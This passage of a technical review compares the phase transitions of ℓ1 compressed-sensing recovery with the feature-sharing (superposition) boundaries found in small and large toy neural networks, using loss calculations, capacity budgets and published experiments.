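P = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A,

and all its powers are equal to P. The conditions therefore reduce to two checks on a single N×N matrix: the diagonal entries should be close to δ, and the off-diagonal ones should be of order 1/√N.

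The squares of the entries in row i of P add up to Pᵢᵢ. If the diagonal entries equal δ, the off-diagonal entries in each row have a mean square of δ(1 − δ)/(N − 1), whatever the matrix. The second check therefore tests whether this fixed total is spread over many columns or concentrated on a few.

| Matrix | N | m | Diagonal of P | Largest off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5, give or take 0.02 | about 0.08 |
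| Spikes and Sines, with cosines | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 500 perpendicular pairs of opposite columns | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest Fourier frequencies | 1,000 | 251 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Triangles in 1,000 perpendicular planes | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last three matrices fail the second check, and none of them follows the recovery curve.

### Repeated and opposite columns

ℓ1 recovery cannot tell two equal columns apart, so it fails for every vector that is active on either of them. A single such pair is enough to spoil the transition. With 1,000 signed entries, 500 measurements and 150 active entries, a Gaussian matrix almost never fails. If two of its columns were equal, about 28% of random vectors would be active on at least one of them, and the success rate could not exceed 72%, however large the problem became at the same proportions.

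For signed vectors, opposite columns are just as harmful as equal ones. With nonnegative entries, opposite columns cause a failure only when both are active, since ℓ1 recovery then reduces both entries until one reaches zero. If all 1,000 columns form opposite pairs along 500 perpendicular axes, recovery succeeds exactly when no pair has both columns active. The success rate falls to one half at about 37 active entries, while the Gaussian threshold for these dimensions is 279. This 50% point grows only like √N, so the gap widens with size and the corresponding ρ goes to zero.

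### Strong overlaps between columns

Large overlaps between the columns of A do not necessarily move the threshold. Two columns of a random 0/1 matrix are typically only 60 degrees apart, yet these matrices followed the curve in the 2009 experiments. Their columns all share a component along the all-ones vector, and making the rows perpendicular removes nearly all of it, so the off-diagonal entries of P are small.

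Overlaps that remain in P can make recovery fail below the Gaussian threshold. Suppose the measurements are the 251 lowest Fourier coefficients of a vector with 1,000 entries on a circle, counting sines and cosines separately. Neighbouring columns are then nearly the same. For signed vectors, recovery fails whenever two neighbouring entries are active with opposite signs, because the certificate would have to drop from 1 to −1 between them while staying between these values at all other positions, and a sum of low frequencies cannot change that fast. More than half of random vectors with 40 active entries contain such a pair, even though the Gaussian threshold is about 67 active entries.

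For nonnegative vectors, the same matrix outperforms a Gaussian one. It recovers every nonnegative vector with up to 125 active entries, by the argument used earlier for columns of the form (t, t², …, tᵐ), while the Gaussian weak threshold is about 92. Strong overlaps between columns can move the boundary in either direction, depending on the signs of the vector's entries.

### Many small blocks

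A matrix can also split into blocks that are separate recovery problems, as in MRI scans that skip whole lines. If the block size is fixed and the number of blocks grows, then at any fixed sparsity ratio recovery will almost certainly fail in at least one block, and so for the whole vector.

Suppose a matrix is made of 1,000 blocks, each containing three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in its own two-dimensional plane. With nonnegative entries, a block fails only when all three of its features are active. The success rate for recovering the whole 3,000-entry vector falls to one half at about 265 active entries, compared with a Gaussian threshold of roughly 1,390. But a typical failure at that point affects only one block and leaves the other 2,997 entries correct, so a score for individual features would barely change.

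The curve can still hold if the blocks grow with the problem, as Monajemi and Donoho found for the MRI scans. With √N blocks of √N unknowns each, the largest off-diagonal entries of P are of order N^(−1/4) or more, which is too large for the theorem of Dudeja and colleagues to apply. The theorem's conditions on P are therefore not necessary for universality.

### Fourier measurements of images

Fourier measurements followed the Gaussian curve in experiments where the unknown vector itself was sparse. Photographs and medical images are approximately sparse in a wavelet basis rather than pixel by pixel. The elements of this basis are localised patterns of different sizes. For these images, the matrix A combines the Fourier transform with the wavelet basis, and its columns differ greatly.

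The simplest example is the coefficient for the image's average brightness, which depends only on the zero frequency. If one measures a random quarter of the frequencies, there is a 75% chance of missing the zero frequency, and A then has a column of zeros. More generally, Pᵢᵢ is the share of wavelet i's energy at the measured frequencies. Coarse wavelets have their energy at a few low frequencies, so their diagonal entries can be far from δ.

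The usual remedy is to sample low frequencies more densely. In *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing*, Alberti, Felisi and Güleken (2026) describe choosing each frequency with probability proportional to the square of its local coherence, which is its largest overlap with any element of the wavelet basis. Recovery then needs a number of measurements proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant is unspecified, so the guarantee does not locate a phase boundary.

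Denser sampling also leaves the columns unequal. Coarse coefficients become easier to recover than fine ones, so success depends on which coefficients are active as well as how many. In a two-dimensional wavelet transform, three quarters of the coefficients belong to the finest scale, so most randomly chosen active positions are there. Natural images have more of their large coefficients at coarse scales, so an image can be recoverable when a random vector with the same k is not.

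Alberti and colleagues also compared wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated patterns suited to edges. For images that are smooth apart from curved edges, shearlets reach a given accuracy with roughly the square root of the number of coefficients that wavelets need. Yet the two systems needed about the same number of measurements in phase diagrams that varied the share of measured frequencies and the complexity of the images. If k/m determined the boundary, shearlets should have needed far fewer. The analysis also points to this result, because shearlets overlap more with individual frequencies and, even under favourable assumptions, the theoretical requirement grows like the square of the number of shearlet coefficients.

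Part of this difference comes from the recovery method. There are more shearlets than pixels, and the method minimises the sum of absolute shearlet coefficients over possible images, which is not the ℓ1 problem behind the Gaussian curve. Even so, the comparison suggests that recovery depends on how the measurements act on the active coefficients, as well as on how many there are.

### What a matrix needs

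For ℓ1 recovery with exact measurements, the recovery curve is a reasonable prediction under the following conditions:

- **Random sparse vectors.** The active positions are random and independent of the matrix. If the entries are signed, so are their signs.
- **Enough rows.** The rows of A are linearly independent, and m is at least in the hundreds if the matrix is very sparse.
- **Equally visible columns.** The diagonal entries of P are all close to δ. One must first remove the zero columns of dropped features and recalculate δ.
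- **No concentrated overlaps.** The off-diagonal entries of P are at most a few times √(δ(1 − δ)/N). This excludes repeated columns, opposite columns and small blocks. It also excludes small dependent sets, because a linearly dependent set must have more than δ/μ columns if μ is the largest off-diagonal entry in absolute value.
- **No special sign pattern, for nonnegative vectors.** Random column signs ensure this. For a fixed matrix, a simulation is the safest check.

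If the entries of A are independent and satisfy Oymak and Tropp's assumptions, the curve is proved in the limit of large N, and there is no need to check P. For other matrices, the conditions on P are a practical test based on Dudeja and colleagues' theorem and the experiments, but passing it does not prove that a matrix follows the curve.

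## What produces the sharp boundaries in small toy models?

The abrupt changes in small toy models occur where two arrangements of the feature directions have equal loss. When two features share one dimension, the network gains accuracy whenever the extra feature is active, which happens with probability p. Because the ReLU removes negative signals, sharing can reduce accuracy only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². As features become sparser, the expected harm shrinks faster than the expected benefit, and at some point sharing gives the lower loss.

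### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues mapped this change in networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the main feature's importance at 1, varied the extra feature's importance I from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions. When the features are dense, the network represents only the more important one, which is the main feature in one region and the extra feature in another. In the third region, where the features are sparse, the network represents both as opposite directions in the hidden dimension.

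They compared this diagram with a calculation for three fixed settings of the weights: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). We consider I below 1, so the extra feature is the one the model may leave out.

With weights (1, 0) and no bias on the main feature, the network reproduces the main feature exactly. It drops the extra feature and uses a bias to output that feature's mean, p/2, so the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4), as for any dropped feature.

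With weights (1, −1) and both biases at zero, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the network subtracts the smaller value from the larger one and outputs zero for the smaller, so each output is wrong by exactly the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform variables is

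∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 1/6,

which makes the loss (1 + I)p²/6. Setting the two losses equal gives the boundary

p = 4I/(2 + 5I).

The network should share the dimension when p is below this value and drop the extra feature when p is above it. The boundary is at p = 0.16 for I = 0.1, 0.44 for I = 0.5 and 0.57 for I = 1. For I above 1, the two features swap roles and 1/I replaces I in the formula, so the boundary falls back to 0.16 at I = 10. The three regions of the diagram meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7.

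The recovery curve has no parameter corresponding to the importance I, so at two features per dimension it gives p = 0.279 for every I. The toy model's boundary passes through that value only when I is about 0.21 or its reciprocal, about 4.7.

### Why the jump needs no large system

For each setting of the weights, the loss is a smooth function of p. The lowest achievable loss is the smaller of the loss from dropping the extra feature and the loss from sharing, so it has a kink where the two cross. At I = 0.5 they cross at p = 0.44, where the slope is 0.06 for dropping and 0.22 for sharing. The best weight for the extra feature switches from 0 to −1 at the same point. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order transition, as do Elhage and colleagues.

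In physics, such a transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system, because a finite system at a positive temperature fluctuates among its states, and averaging over them smooths out the jump. The success rate of ℓ1 recovery is also an average, taken over random problems. For the columns 1 and −1, nonnegative recovery fails only when both features are active, so its success rate is 1 − p², which passes smoothly through 80% near p = 0.45. The optimal weights of a toy model are the single setting with the lowest loss, rather than an average, so they can jump even with two features. In large networks with equally important features, however, Guo and colleagues find a continuous transition that is sharp only in the limit of large size.

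### Adjusting the lengths and the biases

Training can use any weights, not just 0, 1 and −1. Suppose the extra feature has weight −v and its importance is small. To leading order, the loss is then

Ip(1 − v²)²/3 + p²(v²/3 − v³/6).

The first term is the error on the extra feature, which the network reproduces at v² times its true strength. The second is the interference with the main feature. When p is large compared with I, the loss is lowest at v = 0. As p falls to 4(2 − √2)I, or about 2.34I, the best v jumps from 0 to 2 − √2, or about 0.59. It then rises gradually towards 1. The jump is therefore not caused by fixing the weights, although fixing them moves the boundary slightly, to 2I, and makes the jump larger.

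The correction matters more when the features are equally important. With weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 and both biases at p/2, the network without its ReLU has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature. The ReLU replaces every negative output with zero, which is always closer to the true value. Negative outputs occur whenever one feature exceeds the other by more than p, so sharing has a lower loss than dropping for every p below 1. The crossing at 4/7 therefore comes from holding the biases of the shared code at zero.

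With two equal and opposite weights and a common bias, minimising the loss numerically gives a squared weight of about 0.58 at p = 0.7, 0.76 at p = 0.6 and 0.93 at p = 0.5. In this symmetric case, the code changes quickly but continuously around p = 0.6.

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, exactly solved the case of two features and one dimension for a network without biases. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are both about 1/√2, with the same sign. The network then outputs roughly the average of the two features for each, which McGrath calls the "confused feature" regime. He found that the best weights change smoothly near the point where the three regions meet, which explains why the trained diagram is blurry there. The change between same-sign and opposite weights, however, appeared to be a jump. Some of his loss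 surfaces also have two minima, so training can settle in the worse one.

The extra regime seems to exist only because the network has no biases. At I = 0.8 and p = 0.8, merging the features gives a loss of 0.096. Dropping the extra feature gives a loss of 0.213 if the network must output zero for it, but only 0.085 if a bias supplies its mean. With biases, merging never gives a lower loss than dropping the less important feature, whatever the value of p, and the two losses are equal when I = 1.

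### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with two main features of importance 1 and one extra feature. They compared the trained networks with four arrangements, whose losses follow from the two-feature calculation.

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop a main feature | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the extra feature with a main one | (1 + I)p²/6 |
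| Pair the two main features | p²/3 |

For I below 1, the boundary is again p = 4I/(2 + 5I). For I above 1, the extra feature has its own dimension at every sparsity, and the only change is that the two main features begin to share a dimension when p falls below 4/7. The sparse part of the diagram also has a boundary at I = 1, where the extra feature moves from a shared dimension to its own as I increases.

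The diagram omits the arrangement in which all three features share the plane at 120 degrees. For small p and equal importance, the loss of that arrangement would be 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 from giving one feature its own dimension and having the other two share one, so the omission does not affect the diagram there.

For five equally important features in two dimensions at p = 0.05, the best arrangement is a pentagon. As one feature becomes rarer than the others, the pentagon deforms smoothly to give it less room. When that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network drops the rare feature. Gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements, so many training runs ended in the worse one. This let Elhage and colleagues plot the loss of both arrangements on each side of the transition and see the curves cross.

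### Capacity as a budget

With more features, listing every possible arrangement becomes impractical. A measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies gives a more general account. Writing wᵢ for column i of W, define

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

This quantity is 1 for a dedicated feature, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 for each feature in a triangle, 2/5 for each in a pentagon, and 0 for a dropped feature. Elhage and colleagues call it feature dimensionality, while Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues call it capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions are identical.

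Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most m, so a network has a limited total to divide among its features. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one feature to another must not reduce the loss. A little more capacity would therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature whose capacity is strictly between 0 and 1. A feature has capacity 1 if the last bit of capacity it receives still reduces the loss by at least that amount, and capacity 0 if even the first bit would reduce it by less.

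Whether features share capacity depends on how the benefit changes as a feature gains more of it. If each addition helps less than the last, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If each addition helps more, it is best to complete one feature before starting another, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

They worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squared terms than there are features. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant bias that drops out, the expected loss is

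(K − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where K is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴. The first sum measures how well the network captures each feature, and the second measures interference. Sparse features have rare but large values and hence a high kurtosis, which makes interference relatively cheap. If K is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, the optimum gives every feature either a full dimension or nothing. If K exceeds 3, features of intermediate importance share.

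For a feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred at zero, K = 9/(5p), so sharing begins at p = 0.6. The next table applies their formulas to six features in three dimensions. Five of the features have v = 1, and the table lists the values of v for which the sixth shares.

| p | Kurtosis | Sixth feature dropped | Shares | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
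| 0.6 | 3 | below 1 | never | above 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | below 0.53 | 0.53 to 1.56 | above 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 2.13 | above 2.13 |

When p is 0.6 or higher, the sixth feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1, a full dimension, as its importance passes that of the others. Below 0.6, the capacity rises continuously. The diagram has a line of jumps that ends at a critical point, much like the line between liquid and gas.

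The threshold of 0.6 is close to the 4/7 from the two-feature calculation only by coincidence. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has nonnegative features, a ReLU and a separate error for each output. Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold applies to the quadratic loss and may not apply to other models.

### Jumps during training

Toy models also change abruptly during training, with N, m and p fixed. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied networks with six features and two dimensions in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. They derived the loss in closed form and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, so training can linger near them.

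In their experiments, the loss often stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly as the directions rearranged. For example, a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.0687. A hexagon that includes it has a loss of 0.0482 but has three more parameters to determine, two weights and a bias. Chen and colleagues connect the order in which the arrangements appear to a theory of Bayesian learning, in which simple solutions with a high loss dominate when data are scarce and more complex ones take over as data accumulate.

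These transitions cannot be crossings of the recovery curve, because the network's position in the (δ, ρ) plane stays fixed while they happen. They do make phase diagrams harder to interpret, because if training stops on a plateau, the network can have an arrangement that is not the best one for its p.

### Plateaus in a network with 400 features

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They tracked the number of dimensions per represented feature,

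D* = m / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared entries of W. Represented features have columns of length about 1, so ‖W‖² roughly counts them. As the features became sparser, D* stayed close to 1, fell, and then stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range. On the second plateau, the network represents about 60 features as 30 opposite pairs and drops the other 340.

The two-feature calculation explains both plateaus if each dimension holds a separate pair. For the symmetric code, D* is about 0.86 at p = 0.7, 0.66 at p = 0.6 and 0.54 at p = 0.5. D* is close to 1 in the dense regime because negative outputs are rare, so the ReLU seldom changes the output and the network behaves like a linear one. The calculation doesn't depend on N or m, which fits Elhage and colleagues' observations that the number of features hardly matters once it is much larger than m, and that doubling m doubles the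 number of features represented.

Superposition therefore begins at roughly p = 0.6 in this network, while nonnegative ℓ1 recovery of all 400 features requires p below about 0.016. The two values differ by a factor of more than 35. At p = 0.6, an average input has 240 active features in 30 dimensions, so no method could recover the full vector.

The gap remains even if we ignore the dropped features. ℓ1 recovery of the 60 represented features succeeds only if no pair has both members active, which has probability (1 − p²)³⁰. This probability is less than 1 in 100,000 at p = 0.6 and rises to one half only when p falls to 0.15. The network starts pairing features at values of p far too high for exact recovery, because pairing lowers the average error even when almost every input activates both members of at least one pair.

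Besides 0 and 1/2, the capacities of individual features cluster at 3/4, 2/3, 2/5 and 3/8, each of which corresponds to a small regular arrangement in its own subspace.

### An audit across widths and sparsities

If the toy boundary followed the recovery curve, it would move to smaller p as the number of features per dimension increased. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) provides data to check this. Bal trained networks with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features at seven sparsity levels, with three random seeds for each combination. A feature counts as dedicated if its dimensionality score exceeds 0.9. With 20 features, all were dedicated at every sparsity level. The table gives the dedicated fraction for the other networks, averaged over seeds.

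| Sparsity 1 − p | p | N/m = 2 | N/m = 4 | N/m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries of 1.00 cannot mean what the label suggests. Capacities add up to at most m, so no more than half of the features can have a dedicated dimension at N/m = 2, and no more than an eighth at N/m = 8. The discrepancy comes from the formula that Bal prints for the score,

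‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

in which wᵢ should have unit length in the denominator. Without that adjustment, the length of wᵢ cancels out and even a nearly zero column can score 1, as Bal notes in an example. If the rows of W are perpendicular and of length one, as in the solution of a linear network, every column scores 1 however short it is. For opposite pairs of unit columns, the score is 1/2.

The score is thus a local version of D*, and the table shows where networks leave the plateau at D* = 1. This boundary is still useful because it marks where the ReLU lets the network represent more features than a linear network could.

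The table shows that a network with more features per dimension needs more sparsity before superposition dominates, although Bal concludes the opposite. At p = 0.7, 74% of the features are already in superposition at N/m = 2, but none are at N/m = 4 or 8, where the change is only half complete at p = 0.4. Bal also says, when discussing the table, that the transition comes later at the two higher ratios.

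The next table compares the points where half the features have left the plateau with the recovery curve for nonnegative vectors. The value for N/m = 2 is interpolated between p = 1 and p = 0.7.

| N/m | p at the half-way point | ρ there | p on the recovery curve | ρ on the recovery curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.279 | 0.558 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.091 | 0.365 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.033 | 0.264 |

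Both boundaries move to smaller p as N/m increases from 2 to 4. The toy boundary does not move between 4 and 8, while the recovery threshold falls by almost two thirds. All three half-way points lie above ρ = 1, where ℓ1 recovery is impossible for any matrix. The half-way points are rough because the grid has only seven levels of sparsity, but a finer grid could not remove a gap this large.

The late transition at higher N/m may be due more to training than to where the optimum lies. According to the two-feature calculation, forming pairs at p = 0.7 would lower the total loss by about 2.4% at N/m = 2 but by only 0.3% at N/m = 8, where the many dropped features account for most of the loss. Gradient descent could easily fail to find such a small improvement.

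Training certainly distorted the sparse end of Bal's first sweep. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, no features need to share a dimension, yet after 1,500 training steps about 8% of them appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, every feature had a dedicated dimension and the loss was close to zero. The network had needed more time because a feature that is active in one input out of a hundred provides little training signal. Bal warns that any replication at high sparsity should check for this error. The check is easy with equal numbers of features and dimensions, because the right answer is known, but harder when there are more features than dimensions.

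In the most extreme network, with 160 features and p = 0.01, every feature scored about 0.08, low enough to count as dropped under the audit's first rule. But the columns had an average squared length of 1.40, so the network represented all the features. Bal describes this as a third regime, in which each feature overlaps slightly with many others. Correcting the score for column length gives a capacity of about 0.11 per feature, close to the largest possible average of 20/160, or 0.125. The features share the space almost equally and with little waste. Of the audit's networks with eight features per dimension, only this one is on the recoverable side of the curve.

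When features differ in importance, a network may drop some of them even on the side of the recovery curve where ℓ1 succeeds. In another of Bal's experiments, 32 features, each 10% less important than the one before, shared 8 dimensions at p = 0.05. The network represented 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. At four features per dimension, the recovery curve allows p up to 0.091, so ℓ1 with a large Gaussian matrix of the same proportions would recover all the features.

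### Are these boundaries universal?

The recovery curve is universal in that many different matrices share it for a given decoder. A toy model learns its matrix, so the comparable question is whether its phase boundary stays the same when the rest of the set-up changes.

The phase diagram changes with the activation function. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the phase diagrams and reported in a comment on the 2022 paper that they look quite different for different activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues later published diagrams for the ReLU, the quadratic function and GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, in both their own network and that of Elhage and colleagues. In their own network, which computes a sum of squares, the diagrams for all three functions had the same general shape, though the details varied with the activation function and the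 task. When features were dense, the network switched abruptly between dropping a feature and giving it a dedicated dimension, and when they were sparse, there was a region where features shared dimensions. With six features in three dimensions, the network of Elhage and colleagues kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This did not happen in the sum-of-squares network, or in either network with five dimensions.

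The two networks also differ in how features share dimensions. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, features form separate opposite pairs, so capacity stays near 1/2 over a large region. In the sum-of-squares network, all the sharing features overlap in one large block, so capacity changes steadily.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows theoretically how strong the effect can be when an odd power, tʳ, replaces the ReLU and feature values are symmetric around zero. Compared with always outputting zero, dedicated features reduce the loss by an amount of order pm, and so does any linear network. Superposition achieves a reduction of order pmʳ when r is at least 3, there are at least mʳ features, and p is below about 1/mʳ. Ignoring constant factors, ten dimensions with a cubic activation can then reduce the loss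 as much as a thousand dimensions with dedicated features, provided p is below about 1/1,000. With a fifth power, ten dimensions can match a hundred thousand, but p must be below about 1/100,000.

The sizes of the feature values also move the boundary. If active features always equal 1 instead of being uniform on [0, 1], dropping the extra feature costs Ip(1 − p) and sharing costs (1 + I)p², so the fixed codes cross at

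p = I/(1 + 2I).

At I = 0.5 the boundary falls from 0.44 to 0.25. The recovery curve does not move because it does not depend on the sizes of the active entries.

In all the small models, sharing dimensions becomes worthwhile once collisions between features are rare enough. The activation function, feature values, importances and biases together determine how rare they must be.

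## Does a large toy model have a transition on the recovery curve?

The recovery curve describes large systems, while most of the 2022 phase diagrams come from networks with a handful of features. Guo and colleagues trained toy models large enough for a fairer comparison, most of them with 10,000 equally important features. These networks do have a transition, from dropping some features when narrow to representing all of them when wide. With 50 active features per input, the transition occurs at a width of roughly 340, while ℓ1 recovery needs about 307 dimensions.

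### Two groups of features

The network is the same as in the 2022 work, except that active features take values uniform on [0, 2] instead of [0, 1], which only rescales the problem. Active values then have mean 1 and mean square 4/3. In the basic experiments, every feature is active with the same probability p = k/N.

Each column of W starts as a random vector of length one, so every feature begins with its own direction. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, drawing a fresh batch of inputs at each step, and did not use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights. Training for 50,000 steps did not change the results, which were nearly identical across ten random seeds.

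At small widths, the columns fall into two groups, one with lengths of order 1 and the other with lengths close to zero. The features all have the same statistics, so nothing in the data determines which features get the long columns. As the width grows, more columns have lengths of order 1, until all of them do. Guo and colleagues call the width at which this happens the critical width, m*.

They count the represented features with

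r = (Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴,

which equals the number of nonzero columns if those columns all have the same length. The fraction r/N rises continuously to 1 at m* and stays there. The small models jump from one arrangement to another, but here nothing jumps, and only the way r/N depends on the width changes abruptly. Even that change is perfectly sharp only in the limit where k and m are large but much smaller than N.

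The evidence for the transition is the split in the column lengths. The loss curve also bends near m*, but the bend alone would be weak evidence. Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all columns had to have the same length, so the network could not drop anything, and its loss curve bent similarly.

### What it costs to represent a feature

Dropping a feature costs the same at every width. With values up to 2, the expected squared error of a dropped feature becomes

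4p/3 − p².

A represented feature suffers from crosstalk, the interference from other active features. About pr of the represented features are active at a time, and their values have a mean square of 4/3. When r is much larger than m, the squared overlap between two columns of length one averages at least about 1/m, and trained networks come close to this minimum. The crosstalk therefore has a variance of about

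4pr/(3m),

or 4k/(3m) if the network represents everything. For k = 50 and m = 350, its standard deviation is 0.44, almost half the average active value.

At p = 0.005, there are 199 inactive features for every active one, and their combined crosstalk would swamp the signal if the ReLU let it through. Training therefore makes the biases negative. The resulting cut-off silences most inactive features but also lowers the outputs of active ones. If the crosstalk is small, the best compromise leaves an error per represented feature of about

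(2p²r/3m) log(1/p).

Adding up the errors of both groups, and ignoring the small p² term, gives a total loss of

(N − r)(4p/3) + (2p²r²/3m) log(1/p).

The second term grows as r² because each additional feature both suffers from crosstalk and adds to everyone else's. The sum is smallest at r = m/(p log(1/p)). If this exceeds N, the network represents every feature. The critical width is therefore

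m* = k log(N/k),

which is the scaling known from compressed sensing. Guo and colleagues found that the critical widths of trained networks with different numbers of active features line up after division by k log(N/k). The same scaling also describes the width that a one-step decoder needs when the feature directions are fixed.

### The constant in front

For k = 50 the formula gives 265, which is too low because the formula assumes that the cut-off is small compared with the active values. At a width of 265 the cut-off would be about 1.63 on a scale that ends at 2, so it would also silence about 80% of the active features.

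The formula also gets the effect of the feature values wrong. For active values with mean 1 and variance σ², the full version is

m* = [4σ²/(1 + σ²)] k log(N/k),

which rises with the spread of the values. In trained networks with 16 active features, Guo and colleagues found that the critical width falls as the spread grows. Their approximation reproduces this trend when they solve it numerically, so the problem lies in the simplified formula.

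Allowing for a large cut-off removes both problems. To silence the inactive features, the cut-off c has to be about √(2 log(1/p)) times the standard deviation of the crosstalk. For very sparse features the crosstalk is then small, but the cut-off isn't. The network reads an active value x as a multiple of x − c, or as zero if x is below c. With the best multiple, and values uniform on [0, 2], representing a feature reduces the loss by

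p(2 − c)(4 + c)²/24.

At a given width, c² is proportional to r, so the total reduction is proportional to c²(2 − c)(4 + c)². This is largest at c ≈ 1.43, which gives

m* ≈ 1.3 k log(N/k),

or about 344 for k = 50. If the active values range only from 0.48 to 1.52, the same calculation gives a constant of about 1.8. A wider spread thus lowers the critical width, as in the trained networks. The simplified formula gives constants of 1 and 0.33 for these two cases.

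### How close is the transition to the recovery curve?

The table compares the widths for N = 10,000 and k = 50. The third row gives the numerical solution of the approximation, with the number of active features held at its mean.

| Criterion | Width |
|---|---|
| k log(N/k) | 265 |
| ℓ1 recovery of nonnegative vectors | 307 |
| Crosstalk approximation, solved numerically | about 340 |
| Smallest width in Guo and colleagues' data for full representation | 350 |

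Guo and colleagues did not try to locate the critical point precisely and trained networks only at certain widths, so the true transition may be somewhat below 350. With this sparsity and these feature values, the network seems to need about 10% more dimensions than ℓ1 recovery.

The near match does not hold at every sparsity. For extremely sparse features, ℓ1 recovery needs about 2k log(N/k) measurements, while the toy model's constant stays at about 1.3. By these estimates, the two boundaries cross when roughly one feature in 12,000 is active. For sparser features, the toy model starts to represent everything at a smaller width than ℓ1 recovery needs, and in the limit it needs about 65% as many dimensions. The toy model's boundary also moves with the spread of the active values, which does not affect ℓ1 recovery.

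The two boundaries also mark different changes. ℓ1 recovery usually returns the exact vector just above its threshold and usually fails just below it. A toy model at its critical width m* reproduces its features poorly. According to the approximation, a represented feature still has about half the expected squared error of a dropped one. A slightly narrower model drops only a few features.

At p = 0.005, the recovery curve allows about 32.6 features per dimension. The toy model reaches full representation at about 29 per dimension, and Guo and colleagues report that r/m peaks near the transition, so narrower networks represent fewer features per dimension. If the learned directions behaved like random ones, ℓ1 could therefore recover the represented features at every width in this experiment, even though the network's own output is inaccurate. For features active less than about once in 12,000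 inputs, however, the estimates above suggest that a network near its critical width would represent more features than ℓ1 could recover.

### No dedicated features on either side

In the small models, dense features get dedicated dimensions and sparse ones share dimensions. The large sparse models have no such boundary between dedicated and shared dimensions. They represented more than m features at every width Guo and colleagues tested, so they were in superposition on both sides of the transition.

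They also show why a purely dedicated solution cannot be the best. Suppose that m features have perpendicular directions and the network drops the rest. Giving one dropped feature the direction opposite to a dedicated feature removes the loss from dropping it, 4p/3 − p². The errors within the new pair add 4p²/3 to the loss, by the earlier two-feature calculation rescaled to values up to 2.

The change is therefore an improvement whenever p is below 4/7, the same limit as for two features in one dimension. At p = 0.005, the benefit is about 200 times the harm. The argument holds at any width below N as long as at least one feature is dropped, but it depends on the features being independent. If two features were almost always active together, making them an opposite pair would cause errors on most of the inputs where either appears.

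A second calculation in the appendix uses the crosstalk approximation. If the model represents a few features beyond the first m and spreads the overlap over all the columns, each extra feature adds an error of order p² and removes one of order p. Superposition is therefore better for sparse features, even if no two of them form an opposite pair.

### The loss on each side of the transition

Far below the critical width, the network drops most features, and the average loss per feature is about 4p/3. It is proportional to k and hardly depends on m. Far above the critical width, all the loss comes from crosstalk, and Guo and colleagues obtain

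loss per feature ≈ (2k²/3mN) log(N/k).

Doubling the width then halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features almost quadruples it. The losses of trained networks follow both laws.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, had derived much the same laws by assuming that a large network treats all features alike. Each output then depends on only three numbers: the strength with which a feature reaches its own output, the variance of the crosstalk and a common bias. They proved a lower bound on that variance, which for features uniform on [0, 1] is

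[(4p − 3p²)/12] · (N/m − 1).

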